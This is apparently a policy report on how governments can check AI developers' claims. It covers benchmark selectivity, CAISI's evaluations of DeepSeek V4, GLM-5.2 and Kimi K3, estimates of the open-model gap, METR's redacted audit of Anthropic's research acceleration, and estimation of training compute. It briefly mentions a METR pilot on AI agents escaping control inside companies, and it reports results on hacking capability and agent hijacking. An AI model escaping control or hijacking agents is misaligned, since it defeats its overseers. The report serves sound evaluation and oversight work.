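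A developer can make a model look better than it is by publishing only its best results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on average, but its lead varies at random from test to test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer runs 20 tests and publishes the eight best results, the model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points. Each of the eight scores is accurate and would hold up if the test were run again. A tester can prevent this by choosing the tests before seeing any results and then publishing every result.

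### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) says it committed to its set of tests before evaluating DeepSeek's V4. Because V4 is an open-weight model, CAISI could run it on rented chips without going through DeepSeek, using the company's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it had set up the model properly. In the agent tests, it gave every model the same harness and budget.

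The table compares V4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two American models that V4 roughly matched in DeepSeek's own figures. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| FrontierScience | science | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 96 | 95 | +1 |
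| GPQA Diamond | science | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench | software | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | −17 |

On the first six tests, all public, V4 averaged 87.8% and Opus 87.2%. On the last three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 56%.

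PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained or tuned their models on it. The model receives a working command-line program in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. Its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the ARC-AGI-2 set and calls it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

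Chance is unlikely to explain the PortBench result. CAISI later reported a standard error of 5.4 points for V4's score. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 was about 4 points, as it was for the newer Opus 4.8, the 16-point gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 is 2.4 times its standard error.

None of this shows that DeepSeek hid bad results, because it had no access to PortBench and could not have reported a score. Its report was selective, as company reports ordinarily are. A company picks tests it knows, which usually include the ones it has been working to improve on.

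CAISI was also a little selective. It illustrated the finding with two charts, one showing the benchmarks DeepSeek reported and the other showing tests from CAISI's set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind", as the caption puts it. The full table on the same page is a better source than the charts.

### Turning scores into months

To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

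chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures across 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for two models

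ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. The 199-point gap means that Opus's odds of solving a task are 3.1 times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and Opus's are 3.1 to 1, a 76% chance of success. If V4 solves a task 90% of the time, Opus would solve it 97% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260, which makes its odds 14 times V4's.

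The same gap in ability thus produces a difference of 26 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty but only 7 on an easy one. This is one reason V4 appeared to match Opus on the public tests. Both models solved more than 90% of the mathematics problems, which left little room for their scores to differ.

It doesn't explain everything, though. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and comparing the models' odds of success corrects for SWE-bench Verified being easier. Opus's odds were 1.3 times V4's on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 1.9 times on PortBench, which is held out. The larger gap on PortBench fits the suspicion that familiarity with the public test raised V4's score, but it is weak evidence on its own because SWE-bench Verified tests bug repair and PortBench tests program translation. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes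 as public, and that is evidence against the suspicion.

To convert points to months, CAISI looked for when the American frontier was at V4's level. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points, or only about two weeks at that rate.

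The choice and weighting of the tests matter far more than that. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, and each test equal weight within its subject. Two of the three tests on which V4 did worst are the only test in their subject, so those three carry half the total weight of the nine tests in the table. Simple averages show the effect. Readers can work them out by hand from the table, though they are not the abilities that CAISI calculates.

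| Weighting | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five subjects count equally (CAISI's rule) | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| Nine tests count equally | 72.1 | 76.9 | 4.8 |
| CAISI's rule without the two held-out tests | 71.1 | 75.0 | 4.0 |

V4 is behind under all three rules, so that part of CAISI's finding is fairly safe, but the size of the gap depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Weighting subjects equally is defensible, because otherwise three similar mathematics tests would together count three times as much as hacking.

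A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. V4 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind in hacking, so "eight months" describes neither result. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises statistical doubts as well. The usual tools were built for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks typically involve fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may bunch together.

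### Subjects on which the developer reported nothing

CAISI's next large evaluation was of GLM-5.2, a model by the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July, three weeks after the model, and sets CAISI's results on each topic beside any that the company had reported. Three of its four sections cover topics on which Z.ai had reported no benchmark results: hacking ability, resistance to attacks that take over an agent, and safeguards against misuse.

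Developers' announcements normally leave out safety results. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in the 139 announcements they studied. Developers tend to put these results in technical documents called model cards, which the study did not cover and which fewer people read.

It would be natural to assume that a company is silent because the results are bad. In GLM-5.2's case they were mixed:

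- On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a web browser's engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks. GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%.
- None of 31 published attacks managed to hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, a result that Z.ai could have advertised.
- The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to work on an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models.

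The subjects a developer leaves out of its published results are often the ones that matter most to a government. Officials should treat a model's performance on those subjects as unknown rather than assume it is poor.

Z.ai did report results on coding, and it placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it at 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind on the public SWE-bench Verified, so the gap did not depend on the test being secret. CAISI limited how much text each model could use, and Z.ai's comparison may have used a different limit. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking about equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

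CAISI seems to have tried to be fair to GLM-5.2. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the model scored 5 to 10% lower without it.

A government can also test a model quickly, but with less precision. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the model's weights were due to be public, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published a joint result. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Its estimate of overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench, which has just 41 tasks, and the institutes warn that this estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

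Even so, the differences were large. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded networks. A ministry could still act on it without knowing Kimi K3's exact rank.

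Government figures need the same scrutiny as company ones. CAISI's page on Kimi K3 lists a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Its report two weeks earlier listed 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. The testers may have changed the setup or the scoring, but the page does not mention the difference.

### The government's own interests

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to win. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Officials would be suspicious if a company's sales department announced its laboratory's results this way. The president's AI Action Plan had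 ordered the evaluations, and NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its work to advance American leadership in AI.

The choice of what to measure can reflect such interests even when every measurement is sound. The 2025 evaluation counted how often models repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and CAISI gave a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a "CCP alignment score". A government can reasonably want this information, but a third country could not learn from either evaluation how often American models repeat claims favoured by the US government.

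Outsiders cannot repeat the two held-out tests among the nine in the V4 evaluation, and those two show the widest gaps. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its own official scores for one of them, ARC-AGI-2, but CAISI is the only source for the PortBench results.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a test. Baack and colleagues recount that in July 2025 reviewers checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular public benchmark, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the exam in 2025 came after this review. Nobody could run such a review of PortBench. Errors in public tests are common enough that Epoch AI has begun to grade the benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report one batch in which one benchmark passed, three were flawed and four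 came with too little information to judge.

American companies could also have slightly more opportunity than Chinese ones to see the test questions. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, so their developers never receive the questions. But it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it has to send the questions to servers it doesn't control. Nothing suggests that anyone has misused them, but an agency that reuses a secret test for years should worry about this risk.

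In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the leading American models with some of their safeguards switched off. This shows the most a model can do but is less useful for comparing what customers in each country can buy.

CAISI has answered some of these objections in practice, without replying to particular critics. In May it promised a fuller account of its statistics and a detailed description of PortBench. The July report added an appendix on the method and listed every test, including older ones that affect the ability scores. It did not include PortBench's tasks, since publishing them would have ruined the test. CAISI's claim to have chosen the tests in advance would be easier to believe if it published a dated list before each evaluation, particularly since the set changes. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had its largest deficit, and added ExploitBench.

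The reports' content is the best evidence that politics has not dictated them. In 2025 the department stressed in its announcement that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. But in May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model, on five of seven tests. It also published GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking. UK AISI, which has no duty to promote American companies, endorsed the Kimi K3 result.

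American officials do not all gain from a large gap, either. Those who want to show that policy is working will prefer a large one, but those who want money or new rules to meet a Chinese threat will prefer a small one. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed the spread of Chinese models in the American economy partly to their "near-frontier performance" and recommended building an American alternative. The officials who decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China had also relied on a generous view of Huawei. It therefore helps to know what an office wants before guessing which way its figure might be biased.

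### Why other analysts find a smaller gap

Most independent estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have been similar because the best open-weight models have been Chinese.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matches V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier. That gap is almost the same as the one DeepSeek's own results implied, and about a quarter of CAISI's figure. For GLM-5.2, the page gives a gap of 3.4 months, while CAISI's comparison gives six.

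Much of the difference probably comes from the mix of public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 falls in the private-test range, although most of CAISI's tests are public. Epoch AI also says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. Neither source shares CAISI's political position, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern CAISI found is real.

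The statistical method is not the main cause. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its Capabilities Index also uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability, though it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark, while CAISI assigns one to each task.

Epoch AI estimated that the gap between open and closed models averaged four months over the first five months of 2026. This figure depends on how it decided when an open model had caught up, because every score is uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on the index, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released seven months apart. Epoch AI re-estimated all the scores many times from random samples of its data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models, and when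 Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, for 3 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Kimi did not change in between, but a lag measured up to today grows every day until someone releases a better open model. A lag measured at release stays fixed, so someone arguing that open models are close behind, or far behind, can pick the date that helps their case.

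Raschka's three months should be compared with Epoch AI's six months, not its four, because Raschka compares best estimates and makes no allowance for error. Part of the difference may be real, because Epoch AI averaged over January to May, while Raschka looked at a single day seven months later, soon after a strong release. The indexes also contain different tests. An index of this kind rises in steps, one for each new leading model, so a gap of a few points can mean a long lag. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored only 14 points below Kimi, and its lag was 177 days.

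The size of the gap also depends on the subject tested. In October 2026, Barry applied Epoch AI's approach to hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, also by Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI had assessed that model's hacking abilities in September. Barry's gap of six to seven months is longer than the four months that CAISI's hacking comparison implied for GLM-5.2. The two figures are for different models, and CAISI's is measured at release, but they do not suggest that the government always finds the larger gap.

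Open-source advocates have an interest here too. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens by saying that open models have "caught up" on capability and price. But the report's own calculation, from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, puts open models about 4.4 months behind, in line with Epoch AI's figure.

| Who measured | Model or period | Lag in months |
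|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | V4 Pro at release | 2.2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 at release | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight model, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI (hacking only) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
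| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

No single row gives the true gap for every purpose. A ministry that wants a model for routine office work can use the shorter estimates if its work resembles the public tests. A ministry that has to judge how soon a freely downloadable model will have a dangerous ability should use results on that ability and on tests the developers have not seen, which currently suggest a gap of about six to eight months. It should also plan for a shorter gap, because estimates for individual models vary so much and a single strong release can cut the gap by months.

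These estimates cover only models the testers could use. Epoch AI and Raschka caution that the leading American companies may have better models they have not released, which would make their real lead longer than any figure in the table.

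## Checking what labs say about unreleased models and internal progress

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private, time the developer's researchers or read its computing logs. Yet figures from these sources matter most for judging risk, because they give the earliest warning of what the next models will do. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR, which began studying the company's internal data that month, concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

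### Why outsiders cannot repeat the measurements

CAISI could test DeepSeek's V4 on rented chips because anyone can download that model. For an unreleased model, outsiders have only the developer's scores unless the developer gives them access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. A company's staff may already be using a stronger, unreleased model to build the next one.

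Research speed is harder to check, because there is no test to re-run. To know how much AI speeds up a company's research, an analyst would have to know how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Analysts instead compare recent progress with progress in an earlier period and argue about what caused the difference.

Training compute is at least a definite quantity, and the developer's logs record it. Outsiders can only roughly estimate it from what they know about the developer's chips.

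### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training metrics, training compute, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

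The main published evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. METR needed a date for each model, and for those Anthropic never released, it could use the day most employees got access. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

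METR did estimate an acceleration factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The published trend is therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

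The baseline is also questionable. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

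Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at the old rate. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

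METR's overall judgement of "around twice" the old rate also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team agreed with this judgement, though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff as a whole had no consensus.

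If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. The uncertainties are too large for the difference between 1.8 and 2 to be meaningful.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its work was therefore closer to an audit than to an independent measurement. If Anthropic had made a mistake in its benchmark scores, METR's estimate would probably contain the same mistake. The estimate is still much better evidence than a company statement because METR could compare several kinds of records and question the people who produced them.

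### The August report and Anthropic's own threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's account of how the two differed, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

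The public sentence was probably true, but a reader could not tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97, which is just below the threshold of 2 in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

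METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August, public report | AI had not yet doubled the speed of research |
| August, private report | just below 2, possibly above |
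| September, documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Early November, securities filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the company did not go that far in its filing. Its caution has some basis, because its policy uses the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, while METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was slow for part of that period, a doubling by METR's measure could fall short of a doubling under Anthropic's policy.

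Anthropic had a reason to report a low number in August, because a high one would have triggered its own safety commitment. It also had a reason to report a high number, because it was preparing to sell shares to investors who might welcome fast progress. No published evidence establishes that either motive affected the wording.

Outsiders' estimates were also too low. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI was sped up about 1.6 times in early 2026, which means a smaller speed-up in overall progress. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An official who had marked down the company's August figure as a matter of routine would have ended up further from METR's estimate.

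### Success rates on research tasks

A developer could also report how much of its research is done by AI agents without human help. Suppose one gives its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and announces that they completed 50% of them unaided in October, up from 25% in March. In this example, the success rate was 80% for monitoring training runs but only 20% for writing the code that serves models to users.

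Such figures would be more specific than "research is faster", but to check them, an outsider would need

- the number of tasks and the rule the developer used to choose them,
- the method for estimating how long a person would take, and whether anyone made the estimate before seeing the agent's result,
- the definition of success and the name of whoever applied it,
- the full logs for a random sample, so that a second person can mark them again and look for cheating,
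- the mix of task types in March and in October, and
- the models used and the cost of each attempt, including failed ones.

The mix of tasks matters because the agents are much better at some tasks than others. Suppose researchers hand over only monitoring and serving tasks, with the success rates above. If monitoring rises from 30% to 50% of the tasks, the combined success rate rises from 38% to 50% even if the agents haven't improved. The mix can also bias the figure downward. Researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder tasks, in which case the rise from 25% to 50% understates how much the agents improved.

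Even a correct success rate doesn't measure research speed. For example, a researcher might have ten three-hour tasks, or 30 hours of work, and spend half an hour checking an agent's attempt at each. If the agent succeeds at half of the tasks, the researcher spends 15 hours on the rest and 5 hours checking, which is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. At the March success rate of 25%, the researcher would be only 9% faster. If checking took an hour and a half per task, the agent would save no time even at a 50% success rate.

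### How fast people feel and how fast they work

Companies often measure research speed by asking their staff. METR compared such impressions with measured times in a 2025 trial of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

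The trial has its own weaknesses. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* about holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial also did not include large open-ended tasks, where AI might have helped more. Its result applies only to the tools of early 2025.

METR started a second trial to see what had changed, but could not get a reliable answer. METR (2026) explained in February that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of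 how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against posts that present the new data as proof of an 18% gain.

The two trials show that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down, and that the effect becomes harder to measure once people don't want to work without AI. They do not show that developers at AI companies are slower with today's tools. In its own survey work, METR (2026) still calls surveys a "flawed but useful" complement to other evidence, though respondents struggle to answer complex questions about quantities.

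Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Later figures were larger but no easier to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain while publishing almost nothing about the survey behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. METR (2026) calculated from that figure that researchers might be 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive, assuming AI speeds up unimportant code more than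 important code. It added that the true gain could be lower, because AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's internal data could resolve some of this uncertainty.

By October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average, in informal polls that they answered with emoji on the company's chat system. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals could nevertheless be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra explains this with a simple model, in which new research ideas depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

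research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Cotra thinks research has to speed up two- to threefold for models to improve twice as fast, because the growth of training runs also contributes to progress and has not sped up. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra suggests a labour gain of about 10 times.

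This is close to the staff's twelvefold estimate, but the match is weak support for either number. If labour counted for 70% of research progress instead of half, the same calculation would give 2.7 to 4.8 times. Officials should therefore not use personal productivity figures directly to forecast how fast models will improve.

### Estimating training compute

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations themselves with the Commission's hardware formula (chips × time × peak performance × utilisation).

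Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model to test the method. The model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 989 TFLOPS. With 40% utilisation, the estimate is

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 4.4 × 10^25

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training data (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The hardware estimate is 16% higher, perhaps because some of the chip-hours were lost to interruptions or used for other stages of training.

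Developers of closed models rarely publish chip-hours, so outsiders have to guess more of the inputs. For example, they might have to infer from news reports and building permits that a company trained an unreleased model on H100s.

| Input | Best guess | Could be too high or too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 1.5 |
| Training time | 90 days | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 1.3 |

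The best guess comes to 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined factor F follows from

ln F = √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)²) = 0.63

which makes F about 1.9. The true total is then probably between 0.7 and 2.5 × 10^26. If all three guesses were wrong in the same direction, it could be as low as 0.46 or as high as 3.9 × 10^26. An outsider also has to guess the precision, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

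Even the lowest of these values is more than four times the EU threshold, so a regulator can tell from a rough estimate that a model this large should be on its list. A rough estimate is not enough for a model near the threshold, because the developer can stay below it by reporting slightly lower utilisation. The developer may also lower the total by leaving out the computing it used to generate training data, and the regulator would need the logs to notice.

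Rough estimates also can't explain a change in the speed of progress. Comparing two models means dividing one uncertain estimate by another, and with errors like those above, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of 2.4. An outsider who saw Anthropic's progress double could not have ruled out that the company had simply scaled up its training runs, whereas METR could because it saw the internal figures.

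### Commercial secrecy and security

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report opens by disclosing that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

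Labs have a serious reason for secrecy. Details of which training methods worked, or where the remaining bottlenecks are, would help rivals. They could also help a hostile government, so the case for secrecy is partly about security. If the danger is that AI develops too fast for anyone to control, publishing these details would increase that danger by speeding up development.

But the same redactions protect Anthropic's market position, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction serves. The redactions also prevent other experts from finding mistakes. This matters more than usual here because much of the hidden evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much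 more than would be ideal".

However, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. The pilot examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. Companies may find such information easier to share than details of how they improve their models.

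The argument for keeping information from the public is also weaker when applied to a government. On 27 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In the refusal letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify, but called the information too commercially sensitive to share.

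The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case against publication and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument on this point, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR in confidence. But each additional reader raises the risk of a leak, and the committee would need technical advisers to understand the material. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the report, which would take the choice away from Anthropic.

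METR's report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which officials can use to see which conclusions have public support. Public evidence supports the 1.9-fold rise in benchmark progress, but according to Cotra, METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the rise were redacted.

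## What a government needs in order to measure for itself

A government can check many published figures with 13 people and about $6 million a year. That pays for one team that reads companies' claims closely and another that re-runs public tests. Building secret tests costs about four times as much. Inspecting a company's records takes few staff, but the government needs the legal power to demand those records. Among the main government bodies that test AI models, only the European Commission has that power.

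### Four levels of capacity

The four levels are reading claims critically, re-running public tests, building held-out tests and inspecting inside companies. Staff account for most of the cost at every level. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a bigger budget for CAISI, estimates that a technical employee costs the US government about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. It adds 10% for other overheads, and then 10% for contractors and 8% for computing:

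$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000 per person

IFP advocates a bigger budget, which gives it a reason to estimate high, but it derived its overhead rate from NIST's budget documents. The table applies the $454,000 figure to rough staff numbers for a country that wants to follow the dozen or so leading AI developers. Countries with lower public salaries would pay less.

| Level | Staff | Access needed | Legal power needed | Cost per year | Faults it catches |
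|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading claims | 3 | published documents | none | $1.4 million | wrong quantity; some favourable conditions and selective publication |
| Re-running public tests | 10 | products on sale, released models, rented chips | none | $4.5 million | false figures, favourable conditions |
| Building held-out tests | 50 | models before release, some with safeguards off; secure servers | an agreement or a law | $23 million | selective publication; scores that partly measure memory |
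| Inspecting companies | 12 | logs, internal test results, interviews with staff | the right to demand records | $5.5 million | false or selective figures about unreleased models and training compute |

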